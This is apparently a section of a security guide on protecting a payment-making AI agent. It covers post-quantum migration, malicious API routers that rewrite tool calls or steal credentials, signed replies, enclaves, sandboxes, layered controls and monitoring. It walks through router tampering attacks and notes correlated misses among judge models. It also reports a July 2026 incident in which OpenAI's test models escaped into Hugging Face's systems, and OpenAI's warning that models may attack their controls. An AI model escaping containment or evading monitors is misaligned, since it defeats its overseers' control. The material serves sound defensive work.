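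The companies don't name any algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would take. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The firm therefore can't tell from the statement whether its agent's connection to the bank is affected.

Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US offices had said that discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptography in current use but are not "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It listed algorithms for them to look for in their systems, and outsiders have tried to infer from the list which algorithms are weak.

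Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, thinks the answer is probably 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the list covers P-256 and the Curve25519 family, which protect most TLS connections, but not RSA, an older method. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger P-384 curve and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so its new list would probably look much the same without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of these algorithms as broken or weakened.

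Other clues are second-hand. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that works better than it should, even if it is impractical. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Valsorda's explanation fits the public evidence well, but Hurst's objection is a good one, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Hurst adds that operators don't need to settle it, because the remedy is the same either way.

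Research that Anthropic published on 30 November has caused some confusion. It concerns lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, and the joint statement describes the new weaknesses as unrelated to the research. But Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices these standards use. Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI companies have examined the new standards and found nothing worse.

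### The move to post-quantum standards

TLS needs ML-KEM to replace the Diffie-Hellman exchange and ML-DSA to replace the signatures in certificates and handshakes. With ML-KEM, the firm's software sends a new public key, and the bank uses it to send back a secret that only the holder of the matching private key can recover.

Many connections already use a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM together and derives the key from both results. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic, so it stays protected if one turns out to be weak. The hybrid still needs the signature, because an attacker who can forge the bank's signature can substitute their own values, as with 21 in the small example.

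Valsorda advises changing the key exchange first. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later, and a change made next year won't protect anything they record today. The agent's 15-minute tokens will have expired by the time anyone decrypts them, but supplier prices and static keys may still be useful to an attacker. A forged signature helps an attacker only from the day they can make one, so changing the signatures is less urgent.

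Signatures are harder to replace because the firm has to remove every authority with a weak key from those its software trusts. If even one remains, an attacker can forge a certificate from that authority. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, Valsorda suggests temporarily using RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384.

Agents also rely on signatures outside TLS, which a firm could easily overlook. The authorisation server signs tokens, the SPIRE server signs workload certificates, and the agent's software signs DPoP proofs. Fett and colleagues' worked example for DPoP uses P-256. The authorisation server's key is probably the most important. Services need its public half to check tokens, and an attacker who could calculate the private half from it could issue themselves a token for any agent. Post-quantum TLS would not prevent this, because it only protects the token on its way to the bank.

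Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, support a faster move (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A US executive order of June 2026 gives government agencies until 2030 to change the key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to change the signatures, and until 2035 to finish. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. The NSA's existing rules include a 1 January deadline for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

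Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. The invoice firm can't use ML-KEM with a bank that doesn't support it. For now, the firm can list the algorithms that its connections, certificates and tokens use, update its TLS software, and ask the bank and the model provider when they will migrate. It should try each change first on a connection that moves no money, because the agent couldn't pay anyone if the bank didn't recognise its certificate.

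## Services that decrypt an agent's traffic on the way

An API router is a service that forwards an agent's model requests to one or more providers. The invoice firm might sign up with one so that it can switch between models without a separate account and key for each. Other customers want lower prices, a fallback when a provider is down, or access to models that providers don't sell in their country. To set up a router, the firm only has to change the address where its software sends model requests. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 accept a custom address or the user's own key.

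### Two valid connections

1. The firm's software opens a TLS connection to the router. The router presents a genuine certificate for its own name, so every check in the handshake passes.
2. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and an account there, and attaches that account's key.
3. The router opens another TLS connection, this time to the provider, and sends the request.
4. The provider's reply arrives at the router, which decrypts it, encrypts it again for the firm and sends it on.

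Everything is in plain text inside the router, including the invoices, the purchase records that tools return, and any password in the model's context. An ordinary man-in-the-middle attacker has to forge a certificate or exploit a faulty check to read traffic this way, but the firm gave the router this access by changing a setting. Mutual TLS wouldn't help, because it would only prove to the router that the firm is calling.

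The router may also forward the request to another router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that customers usually configure only the first router and cannot see the rest of the path. Any router on that path can read and change the messages.

### From altered reply to payment

Suppose the model correctly asks to pay 4,200 euros to the supplier on invoice 2231. A malicious router replaces the account number in the model's reply and leaves the tool name, amount and reference unchanged. The reply is still a well-formed tool call, so the firm's software runs `make_payment`. The bank receives the order over a secure connection with the agent's valid token.

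The firm's software can't detect the change from the reply, because the provider hasn't signed the reply and the software has no copy of the original. The surrounding text may not reveal the change either, as Luo and colleagues showed that a router can have the same model rewrite that text to match the altered call. If the router uses its own account with the provider, the firm can't look up the original reply in that account.

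Luo and colleagues tested how tampering affects coding agents by weakening the security of the code in the model's replies. On 100 programming problems with each of five models, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. In 60 runs on real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, a hidden security test failed 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering. Developers who rely on tests of whether the code works would have little reason to suspect tampering.

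Defences against planted instructions don't solve this problem, because they assume that the model's output reaches the agent unchanged. CaMeL, for example, keeps outside text from changing the planning model's plan, but a router can alter the plan on its way back to the agent. Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded in 50.1% of cases once they adapted it to CaMeL.

The harm a malicious router can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. With the original shared account, one altered tool call could take the whole balance. If the bank enforces the supplier list and the daily limit, they restrict the router just as they restrict a redirected agent. A coding agent that runs commands under its developer's login gives the router all of that developer's access.

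Checks that compare a payment with the firm's own records still work, because they run after the model's reply arrives and do not rely on what it says. Jonas Weber's approval, which covers only one exact payment, also still works. A reviewing model offers much less protection if the firm reaches it through the same router, because the router can change the reviewer's "block" to "allow".

### The 428-router measurement

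Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often routers do such things. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study, the researchers opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed agent to it. They gave the agent tasks that normally involve running commands, installing packages and handling files. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.

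The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. To detect stolen credentials, they sent decoy Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers, then watched for anyone using them.

| Finding | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a tool call | 1 | 8 |
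| Malicious code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Later use of a decoy Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Theft from the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers injected malicious tool calls, and 18 cases involved credential abuse. The wallet theft came to less than $50.

These counts are minimums. One of the routers that hid its behaviour changed nothing until it had handled 50 requests. Another acted only when the agent was running commands without approval on a project in the Rust or Go programming language. Other routers may have acted only under conditions that the tests never met. The tests would also have missed a router that stored credentials nobody then used.

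The study found malicious routers among both paid and free services, so paying for access doesn't rule them out. It doesn't show that paid routers are worse, although 1 of the 28 paid routers was malicious, compared with 8 of the 400 free ones. Even in a random sample, one case in 28 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. This sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and was not random, and the free routers mainly ran two open-source programs. The researchers also class large services such as OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock as routers, but these rates provide little information about those services.

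An honest router operator can also expose its customers by buying access from someone less careful. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other people began sending real customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The customers had configured only the first router, so they could hardly have known that their traffic passed through another.

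*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed injections of malicious code in 3,332 replies from 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The team sent the routers harmless coding and setup requests in October 2026. The result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the team chose services that accepted credit cards or PayPal and had English websites, and its requests included no credentials and no working agent sessions. The router that waited for unsupervised work in Rust or Go would probably have passed this test. Because the studies differed in these ways, the team warns against combining their rates.

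The tests did reveal other problems. Four routers returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled tools. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and 24 of the 30 came from one router, so a fault in converting messages is as plausible as malice. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for the same request. They could have added hidden instructions or altered the accounting. In the first round of tests, seven of the ten cheaper routers also gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. Possible causes include model substitution and added instructions. Either would matter to a firm that had tested its agent's resistance to planted instructions on the official model.

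### The 400-sample experiment

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agents people use would carry out an altered tool call, which the router measurement had not established. They tested four coding agents in July (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode). They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software.

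The researchers first recorded each agent working normally on three real programming tasks. They then replayed the recorded replies through a router they controlled and inserted one malicious call at a random point. Because the other replies stayed the same, any difference came from the insertion. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, one for every combination of sample and task.

The router altered the reply in one of four ways. It replaced the reply with the malicious call, added the call to the genuine ones, rewrote the explanation to fit the added call, or generated a new reply that blended the genuine answer with the malicious call. The agents blocked none of the malicious calls, whichever method the router used.

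Fu and colleagues tested ten permission modes across the four agents, including more restrictive ones such as planning modes and modes with automated review, and none blocked any attacks. Claude Code's planning mode used an instruction to restrict the model to reading files, which had no effect on a tool call that the router inserted after the model replied. Review requests also went through the router, so the router could tamper with the review. The tests excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so the result doesn't apply to sessions where someone reads every command.

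Changing the model made no difference either. Claude Code blocked none of the attacks with any of the four models tested from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi series and Alibaba's Qwen series. This is expected, because the router changes the reply after the model has finished writing it.

Fu and colleagues did not have developers watch the runs, so the experiment did not measure how often a person would notice. The finished work would have given little warning, since the agent's task completion rate fell by only 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two.

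They also added two defences to Claude Code. An allowlist permitted only approved internet domains and software packages. Separately, a reviewing model judged each risky call, and this time the software contacted the reviewer directly instead of through the router. The table shows the percentage of malicious calls each defence blocked, with a range for the four reviewing models.

| How the router changed the reply | Allowlist | Reviewing model |
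|---|---|---|
| Replaced it | 34.9 | 49.9–64.4 |
| Added a call | 44.1 | 40.3–51.1 |
| Added a call and rewrote the explanation | 31.1 | 41.5–51.8 |
| Generated a blended reply | 30.8 | 39.1–50.8 |

Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls blocked by the allowlist and 9% to 53% of those blocked by the reviewers. The reviewers never examined edits to existing files, although 49 of the 400 samples were such edits.

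Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar allowlist, which blocked every malicious sample in their own test and only 1.0% of harmless commands. But all those malicious samples downloaded from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, which is what the allowlist checks. The allowlist blocked nothing when the attacker knew about it and used an approved domain or a file already on the machine. The samples in the July experiment included bugs and data theft that involved no new domain or package, so its lower figures are probably the better guide for coding agents.

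The exact percentages depend on three tasks and a set of handmade attacks, and the researchers ran each combination only once. The 0% result is less sensitive to these choices, because none of the agents could check whether a tool call came from the model.

### Replies signed by the provider

The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the model provider. The firm then needs an account with each provider it uses and loses the router's lower prices and automatic fallback. For an agent that makes payments, these drawbacks are minor. A firm that needs a router can still use one for work that involves no secrets and no powerful tools.

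For customers who can't avoid a router, Luo and colleagues designed a system called sign-c, in which the provider signs the parts of a reply that determine what the agent does:

1. A small program on the firm's machine signs each request before it goes to the router.
2. A gateway at the provider checks that signature and passes the request to the model.
3. The gateway signs a digest of the request together with the reply's tool calls, their inputs, and the field that states why the model stopped. It includes the session and turn, so that a router can't reuse an old reply.
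4. The program on the firm's machine checks the signature before the agent receives the reply, and discards any reply that doesn't match.

A router could remove the signature to make it seem that the provider doesn't sign. The firm's program must therefore already have a list of the providers that sign and their public keys, obtained by a route that the router doesn't control.

The signature leaves out the model's explanations and the token counts. Routers often rearrange fields or change spacing, and a signature over every character would no longer match after those harmless changes. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call and none of 694 genuine replies. It added about 3 milliseconds to a median model response time of 17.8 seconds. The tests covered rearranged fields and changed spacing, but not replies that a router had converted from one provider's format to another's.

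Liu and colleagues also called for signed replies and knew of no major provider that offered them, so the main obstacle is adoption. A provider that starts now should reconsider the algorithm, because sign-c uses Ed25519, part of the Curve25519 family on the NSA's list.

Signatures don't stop a router from reading the traffic and stealing credentials. An optional layer in Sign-c encrypts the message body between the firm's program and the provider's gateway, leaving only details such as the model's name readable. A signature also doesn't show that the model made the right decision. If white text on an invoice misled the model, the provider would still sign the resulting payment order.

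### Routers in attested secure hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS that needs nothing from the model provider. It decrypts traffic only inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs there. Before sending anything, the customer checks which program the enclave contains, a step called attestation.

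The customer prepares once for each version of the program:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that handles plain text and records a signed description of it in a public log.
2. The firm, or someone it trusts, reviews the code and builds the program from it. This produces a measurement, which is a digest of the exact program that should run in the enclave.

The remaining steps take place when the agent starts a session:

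3. A helper program on the firm's machine connects to the enclave and sends a new random number.
4. The hardware returns a signed statement that contains the measurement of the running program, the random number and a digest of the enclave's TLS certificate.
5. The helper checks the hardware maker's signature and compares the measurement with the one from step 2. It also checks the random number, which shows that the statement is new, and the certificate digest, which shows that the connection ends inside this enclave. If any check fails, the helper sends nothing.
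6. The helper sends the request. The enclave asks the router's ordinary software which provider account to use, without showing it the message.
7. The enclave opens a TLS connection to the provider, choosing the address from a fixed list inside the measured program. It passes the request and the reply along unchanged and gives the operator only the information needed for billing, such as token counts.

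AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same program without an enclave added 3.7, so the protection accounted for 2.0 of that. The delay grew with message size, reaching 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Attestation added 12 milliseconds per session. Model calls in the tests typically took about a second, so most users wouldn't notice the difference.

The firm still has to trust several parties. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its security depends on Amazon's hardware and signing keys. The AEGIS threat model excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from its effects on shared hardware, although researchers have broken other enclave designs this way.

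Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to judge whether that program is safe. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles plain text to 851 lines to make this easier. When they planted ten faults in the code, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging for a small program, but planted faults may be easier to find than ones a malicious operator has tried to hide.

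The enclave also accepts any certificate for the provider that a trusted authority has signed, so someone with a false certificate could still impersonate the provider. The operator can delay or block requests and see the size and timing of messages. As with ordinary encrypted traffic, size and timing can reveal something about the content, and the operator is unusually well placed to collect them.

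| | Direct connection | Signed replies | Router in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a router operator can read messages | There is no router | Yes, unless the firm also encrypts them | No |
| Whether a router can alter a tool call unnoticed | There is no router | No | No |
| Who has to adopt it | The firm | The provider and the firm | The router's operator and the firm |
| Added delay | None | About 3 ms | About 6 ms for a small request |
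| Whom the firm relies on besides the provider | Certificate authorities | Whoever supplies the provider's public key | The hardware maker, the code's reviewers and certificate authorities |

### Company inspection proxies

Many companies decrypt the internet traffic of their staff and software. They install a company certificate authority on every machine, and an inspection proxy uses it to create a certificate for each website a program contacts. The program accepts the certificate because it trusts the company's authority. The proxy reads the traffic and opens its own connection to the real website.

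The proxy is technically in the same position as a router, but the company controls it and has good reasons to use it. It can stop customer records from leaving the company, block downloads of known malicious software, and record what the agent sent to the model. That record is more trustworthy than the agent's own logs, because a redirected agent can't edit it. A firm that banned all decryption would lose this information and would also have to give up the credential broker, which opens its own connection to the bank.

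The drawback is that the proxy collects many systems' secrets in one place. An attacker who takes it over can read the traffic of every agent behind it and alter their tool calls. An attacker who steals the private key of the company's certificate authority can impersonate any website to the company's machines. The agents also can't check the model provider's certificate themselves, so they are all exposed if the proxy checks certificates badly.

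There seem to be no figures on how often attackers take over inspection proxies. The nearest evidence concerns LiteLLM, a widely used router that companies can run themselves. According to Fu and colleagues, attackers published two malicious versions in March 2026 that collected credentials. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a separate flaw, fixed in August, that let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address they chose. Running a router in-house therefore removes the outside operator, but attackers could still break in.

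A firm can reduce that risk by inspecting only the connections whose contents it has a use for. The invoice firm could inspect the agent's traffic to the model and exempt its connection to the bank. If that connection uses mutual TLS, inspection would break it anyway, because the proxy doesn't hold the agent's private key. The firm should also remove credentials from the proxy's stored records, delete the records when it no longer needs them, and keep the company authority's key in hardware that doesn't allow copying.

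Signed replies would work well with inspection, because the proxy could read a tool call but couldn't change it unnoticed. But AEGIS's helper would find that the proxy's certificate didn't belong to the enclave and refuse to send anything. The firm would have to exempt that connection and record the agent's messages on its own machine before they are encrypted.

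## How layers of control limit the damage from one failure

Every control described so far can fail. Someone may switch off a certificate check, a reviewer may approve the wrong payment, and an attacker may take over the proxy that inspects the agent's traffic. Defence in depth means using several different controls so that if one fails, others can still limit the damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend controls at every point where information enters or leaves an agent, including each tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from older computer systems, where strengthening one component was rarely enough without fixed limits in the surrounding operating system, network and applications.

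These controls help a firm prevent, contain, detect and recover from failures. For the invoice agent, checking each payment against the purchase records prevents wrong payments. If that check fails, the daily limit contains the loss. An employee who compares the day's payment orders with the purchase records can detect the failure, and the firm recovers by cancelling the wrong orders before the bank sends the money.

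### Which layers still work after each failure

The table assumes that the bank enforces the supplier list, the 10,000-euro payment limit and the 50,000-euro daily limit, and holds the agent's orders overnight. It also assumes that one of the four failures has already happened: a thief has a working credential, the agent has followed a planted instruction, the agent has made a mistake, or an attacker is changing messages on the link to the bank or to the model.

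| Layer | Stolen credential | Redirected agent | Agent error | Intercepted connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent: the firm's software checks payments against purchase records | No | Yes | Yes | Only on the model link |
| Contain: a sandbox and network limits confine the agent | No | Yes, except for payments | Yes, except for payments | Only on the model link, except for payments |
| Contain: the bank enforces the supplier list and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
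| Detect: an employee compares held orders with purchase records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recover: the firm cancels wrong orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recover: the firm stops the agent's program | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also has a credential |
| Recover: the bank disables the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A thief's orders go straight to the bank, so neither the firm's own checks nor stopping the agent's program affects them. The layers that work in all four cases work because every payment must pass through the bank. The employee must also get the list of held orders directly from the bank, since a redirected agent or an attacker on its connection could supply a false list.

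A dishonest supplier could still get an invoice for undelivered goods past all these layers if the invoice matches a genuine purchase order. The firm also has to check delivery records to catch this.

### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are independent if the failure of one makes failure of the others no more likely. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

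Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three layers in 5% of attacks, and the layers are independent in the other 95%. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is about 51 times as many. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 5.01%, but halving the weakness would lower it to about 2.6%.

At 0.1% a try, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is

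1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

A shared weakness makes repetition more dangerous, because an attacker who has found it can use it again.

Detection changes this result considerably. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a separate 1% chance of raising an alert, and the firm shuts the attacker out at the first alert. The chance that a success comes before an alert is at most 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however many tries the attacker makes. So a monitor that detects only one try in a hundred is still useful, as long as somebody acts on its alerts.

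Containment reduces the size of a loss rather than its probability. If 0.1% of attacks on one firm get through and each takes the whole 6 million euros, the average loss is 6,000 euros per attack. If 5.1% get through at a second firm but each takes only the 50,000 euros that a daily limit allows, the average is about 2,550 euros. The second firm loses less on average even though more attacks succeed, as long as it notices each one within a day.

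### What makes layers fail together

A shared credential can defeat several layers at once. If the key that sends payments can also change the limits, a thief can raise the limits before sending money. Similarly, if Marta Klein's administrator login can edit the supplier list, raise the daily limit and release held orders, anyone with her password can get around all three controls. Separation of duties has to cover these powers as well as individual payments.

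A supporting service can also connect layers that look separate. Suppose every agent's sandbox can reach a server that converts PDFs to text, and that server has unrestricted internet access. An attacker who takes over the server could get around the network limits of every sandbox. The firm can find such connections by listing the accounts that can change each layer, the machines it runs on and the services it needs. Anything listed under two layers could defeat both.

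Layers of control can also fail together when the same model is both actor and checker, or when the two are different models that make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that, long before language models, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents running 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure.

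Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same harmful agent actions. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

| Layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
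| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' results correspond to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules were less accurate than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge left only a quarter as many misses as adding the second judge did. This supports the argument in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that a weaker safeguard may deserve priority over a stronger one if it fails in different cases.

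Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same actions. A DeepSeek judge's misses correlated with those of OpenAI and Anthropic judges about as strongly as the misses of Anthropic's models correlated with one another.

The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set covering cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, which they weren't designed to handle. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges in the main test, but didn't have enough data to establish independence. On risky shell commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

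### Sandboxes and network limits

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a sandbox that shows the agent only its working folder, gives it no credentials unless someone grants them explicitly, and lets it connect only to listed addresses. The invoice agent's sandbox might contain one folder of invoices and allow connections to the model provider, the purchase system and the credential broker.

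Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the rest of the machine. *SideKernel* (2026) distinguishes those that share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware, from those that rely on a programming language's own runtime. Containers are a common example of the first type, and a flaw in the shared kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks through that kernel normally still has to break through the software that separates the machines.

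Even a strong sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. If the agent can call a helper program outside the sandbox, an attacker may get that program to do what the sandbox forbids. The firm should put helper programs inside the sandbox or limit what they accept from the agent.

Network limits should also exist outside the sandbox. A firewall that the agent's machine can't reconfigure will still block unlisted addresses if the agent escapes. The firewall needs a separate administrator account, or one stolen password could remove both its limits and the sandbox's. Neither set of limits stops data from leaving through an approved address. If the approved list includes a public file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent upload the firm's purchase records.

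Rules on web requests can limit what a program does at an address as well as which addresses it can reach. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a sandbox that can control which parts of a web service a program may use, so a firm could allow requests that read purchase orders but block requests that change them. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up time and had no measurable effect on the throughput of a test database.

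Some sandboxes can also undo changes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes DeltaBox, which saves only the differences between successive states and can restore an earlier state in less than 10 milliseconds. Restoring a state would recover a file the agent deleted inside the sandbox, but it would not reverse a payment or recall an email the agent had already sent.

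Sandboxing software exists, but *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run them without it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex includes sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, while Claude Code's sandbox is optional and OpenCode relies on policy rules alone. Codex also makes its settings folder read-only inside projects that the agent can otherwise edit, so the agent can't loosen its limits by changing those settings.

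### Logs, alerts and shutdown

A log is useful after an attack only if the attacker couldn't change it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. The invoice agent's tool calls still have to appear in the log, so the software that carries them out should write the entries and send copies to a separate account. That account should accept new entries but not let the sender edit or delete old ones. The firm can also compare its log with the bank's record, because a thief who bypasses the firm's software leaves entries at the bank that are missing from the firm's log.

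The agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often large and repetitive. Tools may also act outside the part of the system that the firm monitors. Nobody will read every line, so the firm needs a few alerts that point to specific problems:

- The bank refuses a payment because the payee isn't on the supplier list.
- The agent tries to connect to an unlisted address.
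- The agent's identity appears on an unfamiliar machine.
- Someone uses a decoy credential that has no legitimate purpose.

False alarms limit how many alerts the firm can handle. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of the firm's 400 monthly invoices, an employee has four false alarms a month to examine. At the same rate, a system that makes a million tool calls a day would produce 10,000 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore them.

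An alert also has to lead to action. The agencies recommend that the system automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For the invoice agent, an alert could make the bank stop accepting new orders until Jonas Weber investigates. The firm should also stop the agent's program but keep its files and logs as evidence. But an attacker could trigger false alerts to delay genuine payments, so Weber needs a quick way to restore the account.

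Even a fast response can come too late without other controls. An attacker can send five payments of 10,000 euros in a few seconds, before anyone has read an alert. Weber has time to respond because the bank holds the orders overnight.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that organisations should not assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, including ones that prevent, detect and limit an attack, and warns that models may attack the controls themselves.

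OpenAI pointed out that controls can weaken over time. Several seemingly unrelated changes may open a gap within days, so passing one test doesn't show that a system will remain secure. The company is developing tools that use its own models to test its research systems regularly.

Its other changes cover containment, detection and response:

- High-risk or untrusted code written by models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers limit its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding group of machines.
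- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that this code can still reach, so that they don't offer a less protected route around the limits.
- New monitors look for intrusions and unusual outgoing data. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them, and automatic tests of whether the controls work.
- Other monitors examine the models' written reasoning and tool calls. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour.
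- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, so staff don't need proof of an attack before they act. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and these monitors can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The network monitors provide separate evidence.

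Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists more immediate repairs. The company fixed the flaws that had first let the intruder in, removed the intruder from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters, and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

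Neither company has published figures on how well the new controls work. Still, both reports treat weekend and night-time response as part of security. The invoice firm can do the same by making sure someone with authority to disable the agent's account is always reachable.

### Measurements of layers, alone and together

An overall attack success rate doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks that failed. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) recorded the messages between agents and their models to identify that layer. Each attack sent an agent a task that would lead it to install a program giving the attacker access to the agent's machine. Han tested three such attacks on three agents with five models each, running every combination 20 times, for 900 runs in total.

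| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model started but stopped partway | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, and the agent software blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack got through both | 243 | 27.0% |

The model complied fully in 325 cases, and the agent software blocked only 25% of those. In these tests, better software controls would therefore have addressed a large gap that the models' refusals partly hid.

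Results also depended on how the agent presented incoming messages to the model. Attacks succeeded against Hermes in 12% of cases, OpenClaw in 24% and Claude Code in 45%. Hermes labelled the sender as untrusted, whereas OpenClaw only named the protocol and Claude Code, which had no built-in support for the protocol, added no label. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the percentages don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

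*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested four layers, separately and together, in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. The layers were signed messages between agents, filters on inputs and outputs, separate tool permissions for each agent, and a monitor for unusual communication. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column shows the result of multiplying the reductions from each layer, as if the layers were independent.

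| Type of attack | Before | Best single layer | All four | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in user input | 19 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Instructions in tool results | 43 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Instructions in messages between agents | 31 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Filters were the most effective layer against instructions in user input and tool results, while signatures were the most effective against false messages between agents. This is a good reason to combine layers that address different routes of attack.

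The comparison with independence is less certain. For attacks on the coordinating agent, the difference between 3.4% and 1.3% is only about three successes in 150 attempts. Paul and Nandy also report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates for the four attack types average 3.2% with the same weighting. They tested 2024 models against a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better.

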